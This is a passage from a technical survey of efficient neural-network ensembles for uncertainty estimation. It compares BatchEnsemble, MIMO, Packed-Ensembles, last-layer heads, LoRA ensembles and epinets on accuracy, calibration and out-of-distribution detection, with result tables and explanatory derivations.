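| CIFAR-10, ECE | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.032 | 0.007 |
| CIFAR-10, disagreement | – | 0.022 | 0.002 | 0.037 |
| Corrupted images, accuracy | 55.8% | 57.8% | 54.7% | 57.5% |
| Corrupted images, ECE | 0.323 | 0.251 | 0.308 | 0.206 |
| Corrupted images, disagreement | – | 0.088 | 0.008 | 0.176 |
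| SVHN, AUROC | 0.893 | 0.884 | 0.888 | 0.924 |
| SVHN, disagreement | – | 0.122 | 0.010 | 0.277 |

BatchEnsemble's members disagreed about 5 per cent as much as the deep ensemble's on CIFAR-10 and about 4 per cent as much on SVHN. If we treat these ratios loosely as 1 − r, the correlation between members is about 0.95. BatchEnsemble's accuracy and calibration were close to the single network's, as expected from averaging four nearly identical predictions.

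The AUROC row is weaker evidence about disagreement because its scores are the highest class probabilities in the averaged predictions. Monte Carlo dropout had twelve times BatchEnsemble's disagreement on SVHN but a slightly lower AUROC. Nobody ranked the images by BatchEnsemble's disagreement, which was about five times as high on SVHN as on CIFAR-10. Kirsch's experiments showed that mutual information can rank inputs usefully even when its values are small.

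The dropout figures also need care because Zamyatin and colleagues report that they trained that network without dropout and turned dropout on only for testing. Such a network has not learned to give similar answers under different masks, so some of its disagreement may simply come from the damage done by dropping units.

One experiment used small fully connected networks trained on MNIST, with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units. It measured how often two members predicted different labels and the cosine similarity of their weights, which is 1 when two lists of weights point in the same direction. BatchEnsemble's members almost never disagreed on ordinary digits. They hardly disagreed on corrupted digits or Fashion-MNIST clothing either, although one member deviated slightly from the other three. Their cosine similarity was close to 1. Independent networks disagreed substantially, and their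 weights had little similarity.

The count of differing labels is more informative than the similarity of the weights, because independent networks can have dissimilar weights merely because their hidden units are in a different order. BatchEnsemble's members all use the same units in the same order, so their high similarity is more informative.

### Why reachable weights do not settle it

Zamyatin and colleagues also proved that BatchEnsemble can reach only a tiny part of the weight combinations available to a deep ensemble. If two members' matrices have no zero entries, dividing one by the other entry by entry gives a rank-one matrix. Two independently trained matrices would almost never have this property. In the example with 1,000 inputs and outputs, BatchEnsemble has 1,008,000 adjustable numbers to cover a space of 4,000,000 dimensions. The combinations it can reach therefore have measure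 zero in that space, just as a line has no area within a plane.

Measure describes how much of the weight space a set fills, and a set of measure zero can still contain very different functions. For example, if BatchEnsemble's vectors r and s contain only zeros and ones, they switch units on and off, so the weights BatchEnsemble can represent include those of a fully connected Masksembles network. With suitable zeros, the K members would share no units and would be independent, narrower networks. Their predictions could differ as much as those of any other networks of that size.

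The proof therefore rules out most combinations of weights but not varied predictions. Whether the members differ depends on which of the reachable weights training produces. Zamyatin and colleagues treat the proof as a reason to suspect low diversity, and they test this suspicion with the experiments.

### Size and starting values

The main caveat, which Zamyatin and colleagues state, is that their networks were smaller and trained for less time than those of Wen and colleagues. They attribute most of the conflict between the two sets of results to this difference and suggest that much of the gain Wen and colleagues reported came from greater capacity rather than ensembling. Greater capacity cannot be the whole explanation, because Wen and colleagues' single network was as wide and deep as their BatchEnsemble but two percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-100.

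Independent results suggest that network size affects how well BatchEnsemble works. In *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation*, BatchEnsemble was less accurate than a single network with both ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, it reached 66.6 per cent, compared with 78.3 for the single network. With the much wider Wide-ResNet-28-10, it was more accurate than the single network, at 82.3 per cent against 80.3. Havasi and colleagues found a similar gain with the same wide design, from 79.8 to 81.5 per cent. They also found that BatchEnsemble's predictions differed more from one another than those of several output heads on one shared network, though they were still significantly correlated.

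The starting values of the multipliers r and s may matter too. Wen and colleagues describe random signs, whereas Zamyatin and colleagues drew r and s from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, which they say follows the original implementation. Only about 2 per cent of draws from that distribution are negative. Multiplying a ReLU unit's total input by a positive number scales its output by the same amount, so a member with only positive multipliers is the shared network with each unit's output scaled up or down. Random signs make many units respond to opposite patterns in different members.

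Before training, the weights of two members in a wide layer have an expected cosine similarity of zero with random signs and about 0.64 with the normal distribution. The similarity near 1 on MNIST suggests that training then made the members even more similar. Zamyatin and colleagues did not compare the two initializations, so it is unclear how much of the lost diversity random signs would restore.

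The main convolutional networks rescaled whole channels, while a variant gave the members more freedom by rescaling the individual entries of each filter. This raised disagreement on SVHN from 0.010 to 0.043, still less than a sixth of the deep ensemble's. AUROC rose from 0.888 to 0.911, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 93.1 per cent.

### BatchEnsemble on tabular data

The most favourable evidence for BatchEnsemble comes from tabular data rather than images. In *TabM*, Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and Babenko (2024) applied it to small fully connected networks, always with 32 members, and compared the results on 46 datasets (28 regression and 18 classification).

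Gorishniy and colleagues changed one thing at a time. An ordinary ensemble of 32 separately trained networks did better than one network. Training the 32 networks side by side, still with no shared weights, did better again, because the researchers could decide when to stop training and which settings to use based on the ensemble's performance instead of each member's. Replacing the separate weights with BatchEnsemble's shared matrix saved storage and further improved accuracy. The researchers think sharing weights acts as regularisation, which discourages the network from fitting noise.

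Keeping only the first r, which rescales the features before the first matrix mixes them, worked slightly better than keeping all the extra vectors. The final version, TabM, performed best of all the variants. It keeps every vector but starts all except the first r at 1, so members initially differ only in how they scale the input features and can diverge further during training.

The members were poor predictors individually. Even the best one in each model was no better than an ordinary network, and on four datasets that the researchers examined closely, the members overfitted while their average predicted new data well. For squared error, an exact identity connects this gap to disagreement:

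(f̄ − y)² = (1/K) Σ (fₖ − y)² − (1/K) Σ (fₖ − f̄)²

The left side is the squared error of the average prediction f̄. The right side is the members' average squared error minus the variance of their predictions. The average can therefore be much better than its members only if they disagree, so TabM's members cannot be near copies of one another.

This is good evidence that BatchEnsemble can produce diversity, but it concerns accuracy on benchmark test data. The identity gives the amount of disagreement, but not whether it rises on unfamiliar inputs. Gorishniy and colleagues leave tests of uncertainty estimates and OOD detection to future work.

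TabM also benefits from only a limited number of members. Larger networks could use more, but adding too many eventually reduced performance, perhaps because the shared weights could not accommodate them all. When the researchers selected members after training by their combined performance on validation data, they kept an average of 8.8 of the 32 and lost only a little accuracy.

### MIMO: several inputs at once

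BatchEnsemble needs K times the arithmetic of a single network to make a prediction. Havasi and colleagues proposed the multi-input multi-output network (MIMO), which avoids this by processing K inputs in a single pass. It joins the inputs before the first layer and ends with K output heads, one for each input, while the layers between keep their original size. For a Wide-ResNet-28-10 with three members, these changes raised the number of parameters from 36.479 million to 36.492 million.

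During training, the K inputs are different examples drawn independently from the training set, and head k has to predict the label of input k. The loss is the sum over the heads, plus the usual penalty on large weights:

L = Σ −ln pₖ(yₖ | x₁, …, x_K)

At test time, the network receives K copies of the same input. Each head predicts that input's label, and the average of these predictions is the ensemble's prediction.

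The independent training examples are what separates the members. A photograph of a ship in the second position carries no information about whether the first photograph shows a cat, so a head that uses features from the wrong input only adds noise to its prediction. Consider a linear model with two inputs of mean zero and variance σ². The first head predicts ax₁ + bx₂, and the correct answer is wx₁. Its expected squared error is

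σ²[(w − a)² + b²]

The best solution is a = w and b = 0, which ignores the second input. Moving an amount t of the weight to the second input, so that a = w − t and b = t, raises the error to 2t²σ². At test time the inputs are equal, so both solutions predict wx. Training therefore forces the head to separate the inputs, even though the test-time task does not require it. If the inputs had also been equal during training, training would not have pushed the heads to use different features.

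Havasi and colleagues checked that this separation happens in real networks. They held one input fixed, varied the others and measured how much each internal value changed. In a Wide-ResNet-28-10 with 8,190 internal values, almost all responded to only one input. In a small convolutional network, the members also converged to separate regions of low loss, as Fort and colleagues had found for independent networks. On the CIFAR-10 test set, MIMO's members disagreed as much as separately trained networks.

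### Why small networks hold few members

MIMO relies on spare capacity in the network. Havasi and colleagues point out that pruning can remove 70 to 80 per cent of a network's connections without harming its accuracy, which suggests room for three or four members. But if the members are separate, two get only a quarter of the connections each and three get only a ninth each, as with masks that don't overlap.

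In "Training Independent Subnetworks for Robust Prediction", each member of the Wide-ResNet became slightly less accurate as the number of members increased, and the ensemble did best with two to four members. The 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet could not support even two independent members.

Their remedy was to let members share some features. With probability ρ, the two positions receive the same training example, and otherwise the examples are independent. In the linear model, this reduces the penalty for moving weight to the other input from 2t²σ² to 2t²σ²(1 − ρ). At ρ = 1 the penalty is zero, and the training objective no longer pushes the members to differ. Havasi and colleagues used ρ = 0.6 for ImageNet.

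### MIMO's results

The table shows Havasi and colleagues' results with a Wide-ResNet-28-10. The half-width ensemble has four separate networks, each with half the usual number of filters. Each network has about a quarter of the usual number of weights, so the four together are about the size of one full network.

| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | ECE, CIFAR-100 | ECE, corrupted CIFAR-100 | Milliseconds per example |
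|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 96.0% | 79.8% | 0.086 | 0.239 | 0.632 |
| MIMO, 3 members | 96.4% | 82.0% | 0.022 | 0.129 | 0.639 |
| BatchEnsemble, 4 members | 96.2% | 81.5% | 0.056 | 0.191 | 2.552 |
| Half-width ensemble, 4 members | 96.3% | 81.5% | 0.017 | 0.111 | 0.823 |
| Deep ensemble, 4 members | 96.6% | 82.7% | 0.021 | 0.138 | 2.536 |

MIMO performed nearly as well as the deep ensemble and took about as long to make a prediction as a single network. But training it required compute comparable to that of the full ensemble, because the researchers used more epochs and repeated each example several times in a batch.

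On ImageNet, MIMO with two members that shared some features raised accuracy from 76.1 to 77.5 per cent, matching the four-member ensemble. But on corrupted ImageNet images, its ECE was 0.106, almost the same as the single network's 0.105, while the ensemble's was 0.051. MIMO's calibration benefit under distribution shift had disappeared on ImageNet, where the network had little spare capacity.

*Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* found much smaller benefits from MIMO. Its accuracy was within about 0.7 percentage points of a single network's in all six CIFAR settings, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. However, the paper labels these results ρ = 1. If ρ means what it does in Havasi and colleagues' work, the members received identical examples throughout training. This would remove the mechanism that makes them independent, so the results would be a poor test of the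 method.

The half-width ensemble is a harder comparison for MIMO. It used four plain networks with no special training, and on CIFAR-100 it was half a percentage point less accurate than MIMO but better calibrated, especially on corrupted images. It also matched BatchEnsemble's accuracy in a third of the time. Wen and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about small networks, because their BatchEnsemble scored 80.3 per cent on CIFAR-100 while four separate networks of similar total size scored 79.1 per cent. But they had shrunk those networks by cutting the layers from 32 to 14 and keeping the width, so narrowing the members may be a better way to shrink them than removing layers.

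### Packed-Ensembles

Packed-Ensembles puts several narrow networks into one and runs them together. In an ordinary convolutional layer, every output channel is computed from all the input channels. A grouped convolution divides the channels into groups, and each output channel is computed only from the inputs in its own group. If the groups stay separate through the last layer, each one is an independent network, and no gradient passes between them. The result is like Masksembles with non-overlapping masks, except that the software never stores or multiplies the weights that would connect different members.

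All the members receive the same images, so the first layer can be an ordinary convolution that produces every group's starting channels without copying the input. One pass gives K sets of class probabilities, which the ensemble averages. In training, the members see the same examples in the same order, so their differences come mainly from their random starting weights. According to *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation*, one source of randomness is often enough to make the members differ, even the small rounding differences between runs on a graphics processor.

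The method has three settings: the number of members, K (M in the paper); a width factor, α; and the number of subgroups inside each member, γ. If the original layer has C channels, each member has αC/K. The subgroups divide a member's channels again, which removes more connections. Relative to the original layer, the number of weights is

K × (α/K)² / γ = α²/(Kγ)

With K = 4, α = 2 and γ = 1, each member has half the original width, and the four members together have as many weights as one original network. This is equivalent to the half-width ensemble, but implemented as a single network. Setting α = 4 gives four full-width members, with as many weights in total as a deep ensemble of four. Setting γ = 2 would halve the number of weights, but the actual saving is smaller because the first layers have no subgroups and no group may have fewer than 64 channels.

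The main experiments used four members with α = 2 and γ = 2, except that γ was 1 for the Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-100. Each cell below gives the Packed-Ensembles value, then the deep ensemble's. The AUROC is for SVHN, using the highest averaged class probability as the score.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC | Packed size relative to one network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.3 / 95.1 | 0.007 / 0.008 | 0.913 / 0.913 | 0.73 |
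| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 95.9 / 96.0 | 0.008 / 0.008 | 0.952 / 0.947 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 96.2 / 95.8 | 0.009 / 0.013 | 0.965 / 0.960 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 76.4 / 78.2 | 0.041 / 0.018 | 0.798 / 0.824 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 81.2 / 80.9 | 0.020 / 0.026 | 0.817 / 0.808 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 83.9 / 82.5 | 0.089 / 0.229 | 0.732 / 0.679 | 1.00 |

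With the two larger networks, Packed-Ensembles roughly matched or beat an ensemble four or more times its size. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, it did worse than the ensemble on all three measures, presumably because its members were too small for a hundred classes. Extra width helped little once the network was large enough. With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed between 81.0 and 82.4 per cent as the width multiplier α rose from 2 to 4.

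On ImageNet, a deep ensemble of ResNet-50s reached 79.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 77.9 per cent for a Packed-Ensembles version with α = 3, whose grouped layers had 2.25 times as many weights as a single network's. With a larger ResNet-50 and α = 2, the gap narrowed to 82.1 against 81.3 per cent. Packed-Ensembles was less well calibrated than the single network at both sizes. Its ECE was 0.180 with the smaller ResNet-50, where the single network's was 0.121, and 0.103 with the larger one, where the single network's was 0.022.

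When mutual information was the score for detecting unfamiliar images, the narrow members of Packed-Ensembles did better than full-size networks. With ResNet-50, Packed-Ensembles had an AUROC of 0.882 on Texture and 0.684 on ImageNet-O, compared with 0.834 and 0.525 for the deep ensemble. The members share no weights, so they avoid the high correlation found in BatchEnsemble. However, narrow networks disagreed more than wide ones in Kirsch's experiments, and this may partly explain the better detection.

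Disagreement had no such advantage on CIFAR-100. With four members and α = 2, mutual information gave an AUROC of 0.771 on SVHN, while the entropy of the averaged prediction gave 0.836. Using eight members with α = 3, which takes about an eighth more weights than one network, raised the AUROC to 0.831 for mutual information, but only to 0.843 for entropy. Four narrow members may therefore be too few to estimate disagreement well, even when their average is accurate.

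## Separate heads and adapters on a shared backbone

The members of an ensemble can share one pretrained backbone and differ only in their heads or adapters. This suits someone who has a finished language model with billions of weights but lacks the resources to train a second one. The methods in the previous section don't help in that case, because they build the ensemble into the network before training starts.

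### Where the members branch

Gillis and Trappenberg trace this family to TreeNets, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2015. The members of a TreeNet share the early layers, called the trunk, and split into separate branches at a chosen depth. Deep sub-ensembles, a method from 2019, also duplicate only some of the layers. If the trunk contains a fraction s of a network's weights, K members need

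s + K(1 − s)

times the weights of one network. Five members that share three quarters of their weights take up twice as much space as one network, instead of five times as much. Branching later saves more but leaves fewer layers in which the members can differ. At the extreme is the last-layer ensemble, whose members are separate output heads on the same features.

These heads have the same limitation as last-layer dropout. The backbone computes features φ(x) from an input x, and head k maps them to member k's prediction, hₖ(φ(x)). If φ(x) = φ(x′), each head makes the same prediction for both inputs, so the heads disagree equally about x and x′. If training has made them agree on x, they will also agree on x′, even if x′ is unlike anything in the training data, and adding more or larger heads doesn't help.

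Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024) give an example of such a collision, called feature collapse, in *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*. A network trained to tell 0 from 1 may learn only to detect a straight line. A 7 also contains one, so the backbone may give it the features of a 1. Steger and colleagues argue that many pretrained networks partly avoid this problem because of residual connections (which carry a layer's input forward past the layer) and because training on mixed-up images forces a network to learn more features.

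### Why linear heads converge

The heads may end up the same even when the features differ. A linear head trained with cross-entropy on fixed features has a convex loss, so there are no separate basins. With weight decay there is exactly one minimum, and every head reaches it if training lasts long enough. Different random starts, the main source of diversity in a deep ensemble, then don't make the heads differ. The heads can still differ if training stops early, if they are trained on different data or with different penalties, or if the data leave some of the weights undetermined.

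Heads can disagree on unfamiliar inputs because training leaves some of their initial weights unchanged. For example, a head that predicts w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ might train only on examples with features (1, 0) and target 1. Training moves w₁ to 1, but the gradient for w₂ is always zero because φ₂ is zero. Two heads that start with w₂ at 0.5 and −0.5 keep those values, so they agree on the familiar features (1, 0) and disagree on the unfamiliar features (0, 1), as desired. With any weight decay, w₂ shrinks to zero in both heads and the disagreement disappears.

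*LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024) tested a vision transformer with an ensemble of 16 last-layer heads on CIFAR-100. Its accuracy was 73.4 per cent, and the standard deviations of its accuracy and NLL both rounded to zero over five runs with different random starts. We would expect this if the heads all reached nearly the same minimum, although averaging 16 heads would also reduce the variation between runs. The ensemble was less accurate than a single fully trained network (76.6 per cent), which the paper attributes to the ensemble's small number of trainable weights.

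### Keeping the heads apart

Bootstrapping gives each head its own random resample of the data, so each head has a slightly different minimum. This captures some of the variation that a deep ensemble leaves out. In the two-weight example, however, bootstrapping has no effect on w₂, because no resample contains the second feature.

Anchoring replaces ordinary weight decay with a penalty that pulls each head towards its own random start:

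λ‖θₖ − θₖ,start‖²

In the example, w₂ now stays at its starting value. If the rest of the loss is the total squared error, w₁ ends at (N + λa)/(N + λ), where a is its starting value. The heads' initial spread in w₁ is therefore multiplied by λ/(N + λ). With λ = 1 and nine examples, a tenth of the spread remains. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2020 result by Pearce and colleagues that anchoring each member to an independent draw from the prior makes the ensemble approximate Bayesian inference.

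*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models, adds an anchoring penalty to heads with hidden layers. It averages the loss over the training examples instead of summing it, and keeps the penalty's weight λ constant. Duplicating the dataset would therefore leave the heads' spread unchanged unless the user also lowered λ. The same happens with dropout if its rate is fixed.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer's random prior functions, the main proposal of the paper that objected to fixed dropout rates, give each member a second network that never trains:

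fₖ(x) = gₖ(x) + βpₖ(x)

Here pₖ is the fixed random network, β sets its scale, and training adjusts gₖ until the sum fits the data. On inputs similar to the training data, gₖ learns to cancel the random part. Training doesn't enforce this cancellation on other inputs, so the members keep their different priors there. If both parts are linear and gₖ has weight decay, this method is the same as anchoring.

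The argument about identical features does not apply to a prior network that reads the raw input, since it can give different values to two inputs that the backbone maps to the same features. But a gₖ that reads only the features cannot cancel those differences on familiar inputs, so some disagreement remains where there should be none.

### Repulsive heads

Steger and colleagues train the heads to disagree. Each head follows the gradient of its own fit to the data, plus a term that pushes it away from the others when their predictions are close. The strength of the push depends on a kernel,

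exp(−‖fᵢ − fⱼ‖/ν)

where fᵢ and fⱼ are two heads' predictions on a chosen set of inputs and ν sets the distance over which they repel each other. The method is cheap. With 512 features and ten classes, a linear head has 5,130 weights, so ten heads have about 51,000.

Training the heads to disagree on the training images creates disagreement where the right answer is known. Steger and colleagues instead train them to disagree on unlabelled images from another dataset, or on training images cut into patches and shuffled so that the original label no longer applies.

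They tested this on DirtyMNIST, which mixes ordinary digits with ambiguous ones that could belong to several classes. The unfamiliar images showed clothing or characters from other scripts. The last two columns give the AUROC for telling these from ordinary digits and from ambiguous ones. Each AUROC uses mutual information as the score, except the single network's, which uses entropy.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Against digits | Against ambiguous digits |
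|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 80.0% | 0.028 | 0.977 | 0.761 |
| Ten heads, no repulsion | 83.5% | 0.010 | 0.994 | 0.962 |
| Repulsion on training images | 83.2% | 0.012 | 0.993 | 0.954 |
| Repulsion on shuffled patches | 83.5% | 0.010 | 0.994 | 0.986 |
| Repulsion on images of letters | 83.5% | 0.012 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Five separate networks | 83.3% | 0.050 | 0.990 | 0.939 |

The ambiguous digits are the harder test, because a good epistemic score should not be affected by their noise. Repulsion helped there, as long as it did not use the training data. The letters may have had an advantage because some of the unfamiliar images were also handwritten characters, but the shuffled patches did nearly as well without this advantage. Pushing the heads' weights apart instead of their predictions gave the same figures as no repulsion.

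Ten plain heads also beat five full networks. This seems to contradict the convexity argument, but small remaining differences between heads may be enough to rank the images correctly. The gain in accuracy probably comes from retraining the last layer, since averaging linear heads before the softmax gives another linear head. The dataset is also small and simple.

In a less encouraging test, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) trained full ensembles of language models with a diversity penalty (*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*). Disagreement rose at every model size, but the individual members became worse, which cancelled most of the extra improvement in the ensemble's loss. They used a form of negative correlation learning, which traditionally applies its penalty to the training examples. The result is therefore consistent with Steger and colleagues' warning and may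 not be evidence against repulsion on other inputs.

### LoRA ensembles

Heads change only what happens after the features. LoRA lets each member change the features too, at a modest cost. For a pretrained weight matrix W₀, member k uses

Wₖ = W₀ + αBₖAₖ

where W₀ stays frozen and α is a fixed scale. If W₀ has d rows and c columns, Bₖ is d × r and Aₖ is r × c, so the adapter has r(d + c) trainable weights. The rank r is small, often 8.

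*LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, 2023) applied this to LLaMA-13b, a language model with 13 billion weights. Each query matrix in the model's attention layers is 5,120 × 5,120 and has 26.2 million weights. A rank-8 adapter for that matrix has 81,920 weights, 0.3 per cent as many. Adapting the query and value matrices in all 40 layers takes about 6.6 million weights per member, close to the 6 million the paper reports. Each member's adapters take up 30 megabytes on disk, compared with 25 gigabytes for the full model.

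Usually Aₖ starts at random values and Bₖ at zero, so every member begins as exactly the pretrained model. The random Aₖ still matters. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix, the first step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes that matrix by

−ηα²GAₖᵀAₖ

Each member therefore follows the same gradient through a different random projection, so their training paths diverge, and differences in the order of the training examples make them diverge further. Wang and colleagues found that either source of randomness was enough for a useful ensemble, but that the order of the examples contributed more. Fort and colleagues found that random initialization contributed more in networks trained from scratch, where it sets every initial weight.

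Giving each member its own LoRA adapters, rather than only its own last layer, improves accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, an ensemble of five LoRA members reached 83 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for a last-layer ensemble. But a strong penalty for departing from the pretrained model's predictions could reduce the members' diversity enough to remove the benefit of ensembling altogether.

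### Calibration in language models

*Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos* (Akturk, Sahin et al., 2026) compares several ways to calibrate Qwen2-7B, a language model, after fine-tuning it with LoRA on six sets of multiple-choice questions. The figures below are unweighted averages over the six sets.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 90.7% | 0.087 | 1.16 |
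| Two-member ensemble | 90.9% | 0.068 | 0.92 |
| Laplace approximation on the adapter | 90.6% | 0.067 | 0.70 |
| Single model with temperature scaling | 90.7% | 0.032 | 0.34 |
| Large and small model combined | 90.9% | 0.026 | 0.31 |

The ensemble improved calibration, but temperature scaling improved it far more. The ensemble had only two members and was not temperature-scaled, so the comparison is weak evidence about larger or recalibrated ensembles. It does show that most of the calibration error on these questions was overconfidence, which can be corrected without an ensemble.

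The last row averages the outputs of the 7-billion-weight model with those of a 1.5-billion-weight one, using a fitted scale for each. Akturk and colleagues tried four pairs of models, and this method gave a lower NLL than temperature scaling with every pair and on every dataset. The smaller model was pretrained separately, so it could add information that rescaling the larger one could not. The largest gains came from pairing models from different families, Llama and Qwen, although the small model in that pair was also larger than the small Llama model.

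### Unfamiliar inputs

The evidence on unfamiliar inputs is weaker. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on some exam subjects and tested them on others. Ensembling improved calibration and NLL on the new subjects, but the AUROC for detecting those subjects was about 0.5 or lower in several tests. They suspect that the models had learned to answer the new questions too, in which case low uncertainty would be justified. Their detection score was the highest class probability in the averaged prediction, so the tests did not directly use disagreement among ensemble members.

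*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) studies a model that answers questions about chest X-rays. On images from a dataset not used in training, a LoRA ensemble was no better calibrated than a single adapter. The ensemble members differed, with accuracies from 52 to 92 per cent, but much of that difference came from some adapters being bad. Temperature scaling reduced ECE to 3.6 per cent, but the temperature seems to have been fitted on some of the new images, which is not possible when the shift is unexpected.

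### What counts as the full ensemble

Mühlematter and colleagues came to a much more favourable conclusion. They compared 16 LoRA members with 16 fully fine-tuned networks on CIFAR-100 and on HAM10000, a set of skin lesion photographs.

| Method | CIFAR-100, accuracy | CIFAR-100, ECE | Skin lesions, accuracy | Skin lesions, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 76.6% | 0.145 | 84.1% | 0.139 |
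| Single network with LoRA | 79.6% | 0.014 | 83.2% | 0.085 |
| Full ensemble | 79.8% | 0.100 | 85.8% | 0.105 |
| LoRA ensemble | 82.5% | 0.035 | 88.0% | 0.037 |

The LoRA ensemble did best on every measure, but on CIFAR-100 its lead came from better individual members. Ensembling added 2.9 points of accuracy there with LoRA and 3.2 without, and it made the LoRA network's calibration slightly worse because the averaged predictions were underconfident. On the skin lesions, ensembling added 4.8 points with LoRA and 1.7 without, which is better evidence of useful diversity. The LoRA ensemble on CIFAR-100 had about a fourteenth of the full ensemble's parameters and made predictions more than five times as fast, but it took about as long to train.

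Every member of the full ensemble also started from the same pretrained backbone. The experiment therefore compares two ways of fine-tuning and leaves out the disagreement that separate pretraining would have produced.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured that missing part in language models. Their measure of disagreement, which they call spread, is the members' average loss minus the loss of their combined prediction. They trained small models on text, copied them partway through and continued each copy on the remaining text in a different order. If the copies separate after b of T units of training, the share of the spread that they lose, relative to independent runs, is roughly

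0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

Copies that separate halfway through training lose about 63 per cent. The formula cannot hold to the very end of training, because it gives a loss of 86 per cent for copies that never train separately, and these must lose 100 per cent.

LoRA adapters lost still more spread. When the copies separated at b/T = 0.625, pairs of LoRA adapters had only a quarter to a half of the spread of copies in which all the weights continued training. By the formula, the fully trained copies have about 30 per cent of the independent spread, so the LoRA pairs would have kept roughly 8 to 15 per cent. Even with the rank raised to half the layer's width, the LoRA pairs had less than half the spread of the fully trained copies.

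These adapters continued the original training, whereas most LoRA ensembles learn a new task. Disagreement among the members of those ensembles can reflect the uncertainty that remains after fine-tuning, which may be what the user cares about, but it can reflect little of the uncertainty that remained after pretraining.

Increasing model size also reduces disagreement, but slowly. Across the model families Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied, a tenfold increase in size reduced it by about 17 to 37 per cent. They estimate that the error an ensemble cannot detect falls faster, so disagreement covers a growing share of the total error. If so, full ensembles become more informative at the sizes where they require the most compute, though the estimate depends on how much of the loss is irreducible.

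### Epinets

Ten heads can give only ten different predictions. An epinet, which Osband and colleagues proposed in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, replaces them with one small network that takes a random vector z, called the epistemic index, as an extra input. Each draw of z acts as a new member:

f(x, z) = μ(x) + σ_L(φ(x), z) + σ_P(φ(x), z)

The first term is the base network's ordinary output. The second, σ_L, is a small trained network, and the third, σ_P, is a fixed random network that works like a random prior function. Training averages the loss over draws of z, so σ_L learns to cancel σ_P on the data. The base network can stay frozen. For a new input, the backbone runs once and only the small networks run again for each z.

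Osband and colleagues judge the method by joint predictions, the probabilities of several labels at once. In the first example from the opening section, one member predicts (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9). The ordinary NLL cannot distinguish this pair from two members that both predict (0.5, 0.5), because both pairs have the same average prediction. If the same question comes up twice, the disagreeing members' average probability that both answers are the first class is (0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.41, while the agreeing members give 0.25. If the question has a fixed but unknown answer, like the Swahili word, both labels will be the same, and the joint NLL is 0.89 for the disagreeing members and 1.39 for the agreeing members. If each label is a fresh coin toss, the disagreeing members score 1.65 on average and the agreeing members still score 1.39.

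Osband and colleagues report that a network with an epinet makes better joint predictions than ensembles of hundreds of members, with far less computation. In Mühlematter and colleagues' CIFAR-100 comparison, however, an epinet matched the accuracy of the 16-member full ensemble (79.7 against 79.8 per cent) but had worse ECE (0.128 against 0.100) and NLL (1.016 against 0.745). These measures don't test joint predictions, so the two results are compatible.

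### A spread without members

Last-layer Laplace fits a Gaussian to the weights of a single trained head, narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide where it is flat. For a linear output, the variance is φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x), where Σ is the inverse of the loss's curvature matrix. In the two-weight example, with weight decay λ and noise of variance 1, this gives 1/(N + λ) for the familiar features and 1/λ for the unfamiliar ones, so increasing N reduces only the first. The method can be added to a finished network without retraining, and Gillis and Trappenberg cite evidence that even a minimal version reduces overconfidence. But it describes only one solution, and it ignores uncertainty in the features, so two inputs with the same features still get the same variance. On DirtyMNIST it separated unfamiliar images from ambiguous digits with an AUROC of 0.932, slightly below the five-network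 ensemble and further below the ten heads.

Related methods learn the Gaussian during training. *Active learning for photonic crystals* (Lopez, Loh and colleagues, 2026) used one in the last layer of a small network that predicts an optical property of patterned materials. Its variance ranked the network's errors about as well as the spread in predictions from ten separate networks. Choosing simulations by this variance reached the target accuracy with 935 examples on average, compared with 2,500 for random choice. The backbone was trained together with the last layer, so the result may not carry over to a frozen backbone. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) instead learns a distribution over a LoRA adapter. It reports 1.23 times the training time of ordinary LoRA, compared with three times for a three-member ensemble.

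## How the approximations compare in classifiers

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the networks, datasets, training budgets and tuning differ. Studies that run several methods under one protocol avoid much of this problem.

### The first comparisons under shift

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia and colleagues measured how the accuracy and calibration of several popular methods changed as the test data moved away from the training data. According to *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023), deep ensembles performed best in that study and stochastic variational inference, which typically learns a mean and a variance for every weight, performed worst. Ovadia and colleagues also found that tuning a single network's temperature on data like the training data was not enough to keep it calibrated after a shift.

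That study fixed the number of ensemble members and covered only classification. In *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (2020), Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön compared deep ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout while varying the number of predictions per input. They trained every network on computer-generated street scenes and tested it on real ones. One task was to assign each pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road or car. The other, a regression task, was to estimate the distance to every pixel using a photograph and a few laser measurements.

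The shift was severe. A pixel-labelling network trained on real images scored 76 per cent on the standard overlap measure, while networks trained on synthetic images scored in the low forties.

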